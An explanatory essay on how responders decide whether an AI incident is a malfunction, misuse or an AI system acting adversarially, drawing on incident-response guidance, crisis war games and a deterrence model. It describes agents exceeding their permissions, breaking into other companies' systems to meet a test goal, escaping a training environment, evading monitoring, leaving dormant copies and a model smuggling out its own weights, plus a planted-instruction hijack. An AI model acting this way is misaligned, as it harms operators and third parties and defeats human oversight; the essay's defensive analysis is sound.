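# Deciding during a crisis whether an AI incident is a malfunction, misuse or adversarial action

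## What has to be decided, and why the cause changes the response

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or helps to cause it. Responders to a serious incident have to judge whether the system malfunctioned, someone deliberately used it to cause harm, or the system pursued an aim that its operators did not want. They often have to act before they know which. Police and engineers have long had to tell accidents from attacks, but the third possibility is newer and comes mostly from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

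Suppose that a payment network fails on a weekday morning. Engineers find in the logs that a maintenance agent, which has worked for months without trouble, entered several servers overnight and changed settings that nobody had asked it to change. It may have misread a routine request, or somebody may have fed it false instructions. It may also have found that the changes would raise its score on some task and made them without permission. The operator has to decide by midday whether to restore the old settings and reopen, or keep the network down while specialists search it. The operator's assumption about the cause at this point is the first reading.

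### Two questions and three causes

Two questions separate the possibilities: did a person intend the harm, and did the AI system knowingly pursue it against its operators' wishes?

If both answers are no, the event is a malfunction, meaning harm that nobody intended and the system did not knowingly pursue, caused by an error in the AI system, its configuration or its supervision. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes using an AI system. In adversarial action by an AI system, the system knowingly pursues an aim against the wishes of its operators or of those it affects, without direction from a human attacker. The definition includes those affected because an agent can please its operator with results it got by breaking into someone else's computers.

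| | The AI system did not knowingly act against its operators' wishes | The AI system knowingly did |
|---|---|---|
| **No person intended the harm** | Malfunction: an agent misreads a request and shuts down servers | Adversarial action: an agent breaks into another company's systems to finish its task |
| **A person intended the harm** | Misuse: a criminal has a model write fraudulent e-mails | Mixed: a criminal's agent goes on to targets that the criminal never chose |

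Mixed cases are hard to classify in practice. When an outsider plants instructions in a document that a company's agent reads, and the agent obeys them, the outsider has hijacked the agent. If the agent mistook the planted text for a genuine order, the case is misuse, even though the agent belongs to the victim. If the agent could tell that its operator would object, the case is still misuse, but the agent has also knowingly acted against its operator. An agent that goes beyond an attacker's orders is worse for responders, because arresting the attacker may not stop it.

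The closest published match to this scheme is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It sorts harms into four groups because each needs different countermeasures. The groups are misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes (the system did not know that harm would follow) and structural risks (harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault). Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Harms can also be mixed, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.

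Both schemes rely heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues acknowledge using very broadly. For them it covers a model that has learned a harmful "instinctive" bias and a model that hides nothing. That breadth may suit a research plan, but it is less useful in a crisis, where responders mostly need to know whether the system will work against them when they try to stop it. A biased model that hides nothing may be no harder to switch off than a broken one.

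People often leave the question of human intent unanswered even when they have plenty of time. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks gathered from the existing literature, codes each risk as intentional or unintentional, and its compilers found that authors were often ambiguous or silent about intent. Of the documents on the risk of AI concentrating power, 35% presented it as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as something else. Some of this ambiguity is inherent in the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible, warns that misuse can set off misalignment and that many real cases don't fit neatly into one category.

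### The response that fits each cause

After a malfunction, the operator stops the system, restores a version that worked, finds the fault and warns other users, whose copies probably have the same fault. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists isolating machines and rolling a model back to a known-safe checkpoint (a saved earlier state) among the steps that better tools could automate, and describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. The work is easier because nobody is trying to deceive anyone, but it can still be slow. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home-care hours for people with disabilities mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, as Hoffmann recounts in *The Mechanisms of AI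 Harm* (2025).

With misuse, repairing the system is not enough, because the person behind it can return with another account or another model. Responders preserve evidence, cut off access and trace the attacker, and a government may then prosecute or try to deter. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic said that a group linked to the Chinese government had manipulated its model Claude into attacking the networks of about 30 organisations. Exame's *IAs podem derrubar a internet?* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the actions by itself. A victim reading its own logs might well have thought an AI system was acting alone. The case was misuse because, on Anthropic's account, people had set the model to work and wanted the result.

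Adversarial action calls for containment before repair, because the system may react to what responders do. Responders cut the system off from networks and computing power, and secure every copy of the model, both to stop it running elsewhere and to study it. They also distrust the system's outputs, including its explanation of what happened, and any communication channel it could have reached. If copies may have crossed borders, responders need help from other governments, including rivals. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) caution in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that there is no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

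On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training environment reached an outside service that it should not have been able to reach. Monitoring caught this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI has also notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got round security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it said it would not put the model from the September incident back into training. After an ordinary malfunction, a company would more likely have fixed the fault and carried on.

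### Steps that conflict

If these responses could all run side by side, the cause would matter less. Some of them cannot.

One conflict is between restoring service quickly and keeping it down. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions like trading halts in a stock market crash or the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They break the chain of events, people investigate, and the service restarts soon afterwards. Against an adversarial system he recommends escalating steps, each kept in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Lifting containment earlier "resets the clock", he writes, because the system may have left dormant copies that start up again.

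For the payment network, this means that every hour of closure after a malfunction is pure loss, whereas reopening at midday after adversarial action could undo the morning's work. Gruetzemacher proposes a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis after a restart, which helps, though a network in safe mode may not be processing many payments. He is writing about catastrophes, in which regaining control is extremely difficult, but his lowest class of severity covers events that a single facility can contain, and responders face the same choice there. He does not explain how to make that choice. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework, and he notes that interacting AI systems can produce behaviour that resembles adversarial action without any strategic intent.

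The other conflict is between confronting a rival state and asking for its help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players wanted to mobilise against China if it had launched the cyberattack, but to cooperate with it quickly if a rogue AI agent had. The same conflict arises over sharing intelligence. In the exercises reported in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players debated whether to keep threat intelligence among a few trusted partners or share it broadly, even with potential adversaries. If a rival state launched the attack, sharing intelligence with it reveals what the defenders know, but if an AI system is spreading by itself, withholding intelligence leaves the rival's networks open for the system to use.

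### Cause classification, attribution and the ways to be wrong

Cause classification means judging whether an incident is a malfunction, misuse or adversarial action by an AI system. Attribution goes further and identifies who or what is responsible. RAND's players asked separately for the ability to trace an AI agent's origin or owner and the ability to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

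Responders may classify an incident before they identify its source, or identify the source first. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flight departures nationwide after a telecommunications failure. At a briefing the next day its head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything nefarious" and none of anything AI-related, while his investigators were still looking for the defective equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The FAA had in effect classified the event before it found the faulty equipment. An absence of evidence after one day is weaker than a finding of error, but it was enough to act on. The payment network's operator, by contrast, knows from the first minute whose agent changed the settings but not why. Similarly, knowing that OpenAI had built the roughly 700 agents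 that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did not by itself settle whether anyone had told them to do it. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that nobody had.

Technical responders can do a good deal with classification alone. Prosecutors need a name, and so does a government that is thinking of retaliating.

Treating an error as an attack is a false alarm, and the reverse is a miss, where "attack" covers both misuse and adversarial action by an AI system. The public came close to a false alarm in November 2026, when Microsoft's online services failed at almost the same time as the FAA's network, and faults at banks and the National Security Agency followed. Theories about a coordinated cyberattack spread online, and people in the United States and Britain bought up generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels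 online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed its failure to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July.

The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* concedes that AI did have a part in some of the other failures. The banks and the agency had been rushing to install security patches because AI tools had discovered serious flaws. The Cato Institute is a think tank that argues against heavy regulation, so its irritation with the speculation is unsurprising, but its example fairly shows that AI can contribute to an outage without having malfunctioned or attacked anybody.

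With three possible causes, responders can guess wrong in six ways. Two are false alarms (a malfunction taken for misuse or for adversarial action), and two are misses (misuse or adversarial action taken for a malfunction). In the other two, responders correctly recognize an attack but mistake its source. They hunt for a human attacker while an AI system goes on spreading, or they isolate the AI system while the person who used it moves on to another. These errors can do as much harm as false alarms or misses, as in the choice between confronting China and asking for its help.

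### Comparison with CSET's mechanisms of harm

A better-known way of sorting incidents comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At CSET, Hoffmann used reports in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 incidents, to derive six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. The first three in the table are intentional and the rest are unintentional.

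| CSET mechanism | What happens | Nearest of the three causes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | Misuse |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Misuse |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Misuse, or a mixed case if the attacker hijacks an agent |
| AI failures | The system errs, breaks down or gives biased output | Malfunction |
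| Failures of human oversight | Supervisors do not catch or overrule a bad output | Malfunction |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm because it does not suit its setting | Malfunction, loosely, since there may be no error to repair |

Adversarial action by an AI system has no row. In Hoffmann's scheme only people have intentions, so an agent that knowingly defied its operators would probably be classed as an AI failure, like the Arkansas algorithm. This mattered little for incidents up to 2025, but for a responder in 2026 it groups malfunction with adversarial action by an AI, the two causes that differ most on whether to restore service quickly.

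The six mechanisms also draw finer distinctions than the three causes in other areas, including oversight. In a British visa scandal, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers still confirmed more than half of those tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Calling this a malfunction is correct, but it leaves out the failure of oversight, where somebody could have stopped it.

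Her figures also suggest how hard classification is even without time pressure. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. In another 48, nearly a quarter of the sample, she could not tell whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose, because outsiders usually cannot see which model a system uses. In borderline cases, she assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That is a reasonable convention for a database, but a responder who adopted it would miss more deliberate harm in return for fewer false alarms.

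People disagree about how to act before anyone knows the cause. One view is that responders must identify the cause first, because the right response to one cause conflicts with the right response to another. A second is that they should always begin with the same steps, ones that are worth taking whatever the cause. A third is to presume hostile action, and a fourth is to presume error. The disagreement is over how far initial assessments can be trusted, what evidence separates the causes, how much harm each wrong guess would do, and who is able to decide.

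## The view that responders must identify the cause first

People who hold that responders must identify the cause first are mostly thinking of responses that are hard to reverse. They argue that a forceful response, meaning military, economic or cyber action against a particular party, has to wait. A government that strikes a foreign power, for example, cannot undo the strike if investigators later trace the incident to a runaway agent. People who take this view can accept an operator unplugging a server before anyone knows what happened.

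A victim that retaliates before identifying the cause may hit someone who did nothing and who may hit back, while the real source carries on. A habit of hasty retaliation can also invite more attacks over time, because an attacker who expects the victim to blame somebody else has less reason to hold back. Crisis exercises offer some evidence on how decision-makers handle the immediate danger, and game theory is more informative about the long-term one.

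### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues ran their exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players sat as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. The third group had one official and nine junior analysts, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials.

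In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody told the players who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their goals were unknown.

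Every group spent part of the first turn arguing about who was responsible, because the answer decided what they would recommend. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China to quickly help lock down networks. The players called these options mutually exclusive.

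The responses conflict less than "mutually exclusive" suggests. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue agent both call for working with China, and only the response to a Chinese attack rules that out. The players therefore needed to know whether China was responsible more urgently than they needed to know exactly who was. They found some actions that made sense whatever the cause, but those could not settle what to do about China.

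To answer such questions, players asked for a way to quickly analyse AI models and their effects on networks, including by capturing copies of the model involved. They were unsure what form this should take, but some suggested a standing partnership with private AI companies, which have much of the expertise. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. In the second turn, players knew that an AI agent was responsible but still wanted to understand its motivations, partly so that they could communicate with it.

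Uncertainty can also be a reason not to wait. Players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if the action was itself disruptive. Responders in a real crisis would probably face this pressure to hurry while also having reason to hold back because they didn't know who was responsible.

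The exercises are weak evidence for anything beyond what players wanted. There were only four runs, and the researchers adjusted the scenario slightly between them. The findings come from analysts' reading of discussion notes, not from a count of decisions. The researchers deliberately tilted the scenario towards loss of control and, among other things, asked players in the first turn how to attribute the attack, so it is not surprising that attribution came up in every run. No group had better attribution tools than another. RAND has suggested giving players better tools in future runs, which would be a fairer test of whether knowing the cause improves decisions or only makes players more comfortable with them.

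### The CSIS war games

In September 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, which describes games with a similar format but only human attackers. The researchers put experts from government, industry and research into a mock Principals Committee and gave each of three groups a different scenario of a deadly cyberattack on the United States.

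| | Russia game | China game | Iran game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Electricity grid in winter | Chicago water plant | Hoover Dam |
| **Deaths** | A few, indirect | Many among thousands poisoned | Thousands |
| **Confidence in who did it** | Very low | Low | High |
| **Players who said "we are at war"** | 6 of 10 | 9 of 11 | All but one |

Uncertainty about the attacker slowed the response. In the Russia game, one private security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, another suspected a group of activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to name Russia anyway. Others thought there was little they could do that day, and asked how they could justify retaliation to allies without being sure who was responsible. Players considered limited military moves, such as sending troops to Poland, and some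 wanted room to back down if the attacker turned out to be a criminal group. One player said they had to "hurry up and wait". In the Iran game, where the culprit was clear, players called for military strikes almost at once.

This fits the view that responders must identify the cause before using force, but it does not show that uncertainty alone held the players back. Iran was also the weakest of the three adversaries, and its attack killed the most people. Either fact could explain the stronger response. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would need 30 to 40 games to separate the variables.

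In the China game, confidence in the attribution was also low, yet most players thought the country was at war. China was blockading Taiwan at the same time and had disrupted American military communications. With this context, players were ready to accept a plausible motive and suspicious timing largely in place of forensic evidence.

The players also didn't ask about intent. When the researchers raised it, most players in all three games said it did not matter; they cared about results. In the China game, the player acting as chief of staff argued that anybody who puts lye into drinking water knows that people will die, so the attackers' intent could be taken as given. That argument is reasonable when a hostile state is the only serious suspect, but it doesn't help when an AI system may have changed the chemical dose by mistake. None of the CSIS games included that possibility.

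The lead researcher later cited the confusion in the games as a reason to presume intent in advance rather than wait to establish it. In *Defense through Offense*, her testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Harding (2026) argued that the United States should announce that it will assume destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This would shorten the argument over intent, but responders would still have to work out whom to respond to, which was the question the players in the Russia game were stuck on.

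A later exercise shows why she might want to shorten it. On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played Washington against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent's first attacks disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. The damage was modest, but the disruption would take up the time of leaders who were still working out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or starting one. Such an attacker gains from every day the victim spends on identification, so a rule that force must always wait for certainty would help it, at least if it knew about the rule.

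### Attribution comes in degrees

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels. Much of the earlier debate had treated it as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution does not arrive as a single finding at a definite moment, which makes the identify-first view harder to defend.

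At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intrusion happened, including how the intruder got in and what code ran. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was, including its overall architecture and the attacker's profile. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why, how much the attack matters and what response would be appropriate. Investigators can start at any level, and findings at each level inform the others. Sometimes a political warning comes first, and technicians use it to decide where to look.

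Attribution tends to become less certain as it moves from method to motive. Computer records may show quite precisely how intruders got in, but their motive is a hypothesis that somebody has to test. Investigators usually need other kinds of evidence to be more confident about such higher-level questions. In 1998 American investigators found that intruders had been taking data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a case known as Moonlight Maze. The digital traces were not enough to establish who was responsible, so investigators added intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Such work takes a long time, and most private companies lack the means for it.

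Context can also mislead investigators. In the same year, the Defense Department discovered another set of intrusions, which came through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action over Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites this case, known as Solar Sunrise, as an example of misidentification. The case is close to the best real argument for waiting to identify the cause. The players in the CSIS China game reasoned in much the same way as the people who blamed Iraq.

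Classifying the cause of an AI incident depends heavily on the strategic level, which concerns why the incident happened. Whether a person intended the harm and whether the system knowingly pursued it are the hardest questions to answer from technical records. Some familiar clues also become less useful. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, part of the evidence was that activity on their control servers followed Shanghai office hours, dropping off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Such patterns would not distinguish an AI agent acting on its own from one run by a state, because either can operate around the clock.

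If Rid and Buchanan are right, "identify the cause first" has to mean being confident enough about the cause to take a particular step, rather than waiting until the question is settled. Somebody then has to say how much confidence each step requires.

### A model of deterrence with imperfect attribution

Baliga and colleagues model deterrence as a game between a defender and several possible attackers. The defender tries to prevent attacks by threatening to punish whoever carries them out.

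In the first stage, at most one randomly chosen attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to take it. If he attacks, he gains *x*, an amount only he knows. If the defender retaliates against him, he loses 1, so *x* measures how much he wants to attack compared with how much he minds punishment.

In the second stage the defender receives a signal, which represents everything she can observe about the event, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal, the null signal, indicates that nothing unusual has happened. The others suggest an attack and point, with varying reliability, to a particular attacker, though they can also appear when nobody has attacked. She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliating against a guilty party gives her a benefit, *y*, between 0 and 1. Retaliating against an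 innocent one gives her *y* − 1, which is a loss.

Suppose that, having seen the signal, she thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *β*. Her expected payoff from retaliating is

*βy* + (1 − *β*)(*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − *β*).

She should therefore retaliate only if *y* is greater than 1 − *β*, the probability that the suspect is innocent. If *y* is one quarter, retaliating against the wrong party loses her three times what she gains by retaliating against the right one, so she has to be more than 75% sure. This is a precise form of the identify-first view, except that the confidence she needs depends on the stakes and is below 100% whenever a correct response is worth something.

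The attacker attacks if *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation. Only the rise matters, because the defender may retaliate against him by mistake even if he does nothing.

A defender can see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site for more than a year. The Iranians mostly made the second mistake, blaming the trouble on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage from within.

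The first main result is that attackers affect one another even when they have no contact. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more after any given attack and suspects the others less. The others are then less likely to be punished, so they attack more too. In effect, they hide behind the more aggressive attacker. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence did something similar in 2018 when it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

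The game has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing. Expecting more violence cannot create a second, more violent equilibrium, because suspicion is relative. In such an equilibrium, some attacker's rate of attack would have risen by the largest proportion, making him more suspect than before. He would then face more retaliation and so should attack less, which contradicts the assumed rise in his attacks.

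### When better detection weakens deterrence

Better information usually helps the defender. Deterrence always improves if she has fewer false alarms, or if she detects more attacks and correctly identifies who is behind the newly detected ones. It also improves if she gets better at detecting attacks while her ability to identify attackers stays the same. It even improves if she stops noticing attacks that she can't attribute to the guilty party, because noticing them only makes the evidence against everyone else less reliable.

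But some improvements backfire. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Iran is the defender and either Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack. Each has a one-third chance of getting the opportunity to attack, and there is a one-third chance that neither does. Iran's *y* is one quarter, so it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Then its detection improves and it misses none, but the newly detected attacks look as if they came from Saudi Arabia.

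| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran fails to notice | 1 in 3 | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | 1 in 3 |
| Chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| When Iran retaliates | After either kind of attack | Never |
| How often Israel uses an opportunity to attack | 80% | 100% |
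| How often Saudi Arabia does | 50% | 100% |

Before the improvement, only Saudi attacks looked Saudi, so Iran could retaliate against them with complete confidence. Now some attacks that look Saudi are really Israeli. At the old rates of attack, the chance that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi falls to about 38%, and Iran stops retaliating against them. Saudi Arabia, no longer afraid of punishment, attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks have always looked Israeli, and as these increase, Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli also drops, to below 75%. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel too attacks whenever it can. Iran notices more attacks than it used to, and both rivals attack it more often.

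Extra certainty can also do harm when the defender was already sure enough to act. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Any attack containing it is clearly North Korean. But when an attack comes from a North Korean server and lacks the code, the investigators now hesitate, because they would have expected to find it. The United States may then retaliate less often than before the discovery, and North Korea may attack more.

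Both results depend on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect. A defender who improves her methods in secret can only gain. Both results also assume that the defender chooses her best response after each attack. If she can commit to a response beforehand, she should threaten more retaliation after attacks that are easy to attribute, and perhaps less after those that are especially ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a shorter article for policymakers by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

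That is a good reason to hold back force after an ambiguous incident, but not to wait until all doubt is gone, because a defender known to demand near-certainty is easier to attack. The model also leaves out timing. Its defender sees one signal and decides, whereas in a crisis she usually has to choose whether to wait a day for a better signal while the damage grows.

### Whether the model carries over to AI agents

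Some scholars doubt that deterrence models suit cyberspace even when only states are involved. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites secrecy, unclear purposes and attribution problems, which make it hard to send the clear signals these models need. An AI agent is a more basic problem because it may be impossible to deter.

In the model, an attacker foresees retaliation, wants to avoid it and changes its behavior accordingly. According to CSIS, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to accomplish a test's objective. It is difficult to say what threat would have deterred them. Shutting down an agent punishes it only if it places some value on continuing to run. A government could threaten the developer, which can certainly deter careless supervision, but the developer didn't choose the attack.

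In the model's terms, an agent that cannot be deterred is an attacker whose *x* is always above 1. Retaliation can't stop it, because the rise in its chance of punishment can never exceed 1. Adding such an agent to the suspects has the same effect as making one attacker more aggressive. Suspicion shifts from states to the agent, so states can attack more freely. RAND's players had a similar worry and asked for ways to deter other countries from taking advantage while the United States was busy with the cyberattack.

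States may also have a reason to disguise their attacks as the work of a runaway agent. In an extension of the model, the attackers most likely to be imitated are the more aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easiest to detect and attribute. Runaway agents could well be aggressive, but how easily their attacks can be detected and attributed depends on how recognisable their behaviour turns out to be.

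Ordinary malfunctions can also weaken deterrence. An AI system that breaks down in a way that resembles an attack produces a false alarm, and false alarms make real signals less convincing. If AI malfunctions become common, a government that wants to deter other states has good reason to get better at recognising them, even apart from the risk of hitting the wrong country.

The model is least useful for deciding what to do about the agent itself. Responders who isolate a data centre want to stop an AI system, not deter it. The rule about confidence still applies, but the threshold is much lower. If isolating the right machines prevents nine times as much harm as isolating the wrong ones causes, responders should act as soon as they think there is more than a 10% chance that they have the right ones. A missile strike on a country that may be innocent needs far more confidence than that. So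 the case for identifying the cause first is strong for retaliation against a state but weak for most containment, which would be needed to stop an AI agent that nobody can deter. In RAND's scenario, the players waited a week to learn what they were dealing with, and by then the agents were running factories.

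## The view that the first response should be the same whatever the cause

Responders who take this view deal with the harm before investigating its cause. If a maintenance agent is changing settings in a payment network through accounts its operator gave it, the operator can stop the changes by revoking those accounts. This works whether the agent misread a request, obeyed planted instructions or was trying to get a higher score. The operator only needs to know which accounts the agent used.

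Finding the cause could also take a long time. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says it can take up to several weeks to understand an AI failure. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system in the meantime. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that bad behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and the user's own context, so investigators may never isolate a single defect. Responders may not even realise that AI is involved, because many AI incidents first look like ordinary cyber incidents, according to the *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute.

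On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face published an account of an intrusion in which an autonomous agent had moved through its systems over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts. Whatever Hugging Face did to protect itself in the first days, it did without knowing whose agents they were. A victim can secure its own systems this way, but that doesn't stop the agents from trying to break into someone else's.

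### Where the cause enters ordinary incident response

Computer security teams already work roughly like this. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how teams detect an incident, contain it, preserve evidence, remove whatever is sustaining it and recover. The steps overlap, and recovery can start while other people are still responding.

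During detection, software filters a huge number of events down to the few that people can examine. If these meet criteria set beforehand, the team declares an incident, estimates its severity and classifies it by type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service. Most of these types describe what is happening to the computers. Ransomware implies a criminal, but denial of service can come from an agent that locks out users by mistake or from an attacker who floods a server.

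Whatever the cause of an incident, teams normally contain it, record what they do and preserve data from it in a form that others can trust. Containment means stopping the spread, for example by quarantining a file or moving a machine to an isolated network. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure can stay in place. An emergency workaround may have to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks, while others can be permanent.

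The one exception is when a team believes it faces a human attacker. It may then prefer to watch for a while, diverting the attacker into a sandbox (an isolated environment) to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems. Delay would be pointless after most malfunctions and risky with an AI agent of unknown ability.

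The cause is hard to ignore at the eradication stage, because the team has to know whether it is looking for a bad setting, an attacker's way in or hidden copies of an agent. At recovery, Nelson and colleagues advise fixing the root causes before restored systems go back into production. If an intruder is highly sophisticated and its methods are only partly known, they say the team may need to replace the hardware of every compromised machine. Replacing hardware would be unnecessary if the AI system had only misread a request.

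NIST's guidance doesn't quite fit AI malfunctions. Nelson and colleagues define adverse events "regardless of cause", including power failures and natural disasters, but they cover only cybersecurity, and all seven of their examples of an incident involve an attacker. The legal definition of an incident they use covers threats to a system "without lawful authority" and violations of security policy. An agent that makes bad changes using access its operator gave it may or may not qualify, so the payment network's team could spend part of the morning arguing about whether it has an incident.

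### Guidance written for AI incidents

Guidance written specifically for AI mostly keeps these steps. It does ask responders to classify incidents early, but by type of attack or harm.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry framework, comes closest to asking for a cause at the start. During initial triage, responders classify an incident by the route of attack and the part of the system affected. They try to identify who was behind it later, during the investigation. One category, "rogue agentic AI", covers agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when a user says "thanks". Choosing that category doesn't record whether the agent made a mistake or defied its user. The framework leaves the choice between design flaws, badly implemented controls, operational failures and new attack techniques to a review after the incident.

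Attack categories also don't fit most AI incidents on record. In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 found that 95% did not involve an attacker. However, those incidents came before the AI agents that now worry responders.

Microsoft classifies AI incidents by harm, with categories such as unsafe content, manipulation of a model and exposure of training data. It wants teams to have at least one containment action they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the first day they extend the blocks to similar cases, and over the following days or weeks they fix the source. In a separate article, Microsoft adds that investigators should work while containment is under way.

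Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) pose a more useful early question in *When the Playbook Breaks*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance. They ask what an attacker could have reached from the compromised session, including documents, tools and other systems that relied on the model's outputs. They have attackers in mind, but responders can ask the same about a malfunctioning agent, and the answer helps them decide how much to contain.

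*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a tentative post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the only proposal that explicitly deals with competing explanations. Under this proposal, the laboratory would write a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences, ranks the possible explanations and gives a confidence level for its conclusions. The laboratory could state, for instance, that a model's behaviour is consistent with evading monitoring but that nobody has established whether it was intentional. This seems better for early classification than CoSAI's single category, because responders can act on a ranking without treating the cause as settled.

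### RAND's no-regret actions

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises named three kinds of action they would take whoever had launched the cyberattack, which they called "no-regret" options. These were hardening defences around critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. The players were mostly choosing among possible attackers, so these options also need to be tested for cases where the cause is a malfunction.

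| Action | Malfunction | Misuse | Adversarial action by an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harden critical systems** | Little help if the faulty system is already inside | Makes further attacks harder | Helps where the agent does not yet have access |
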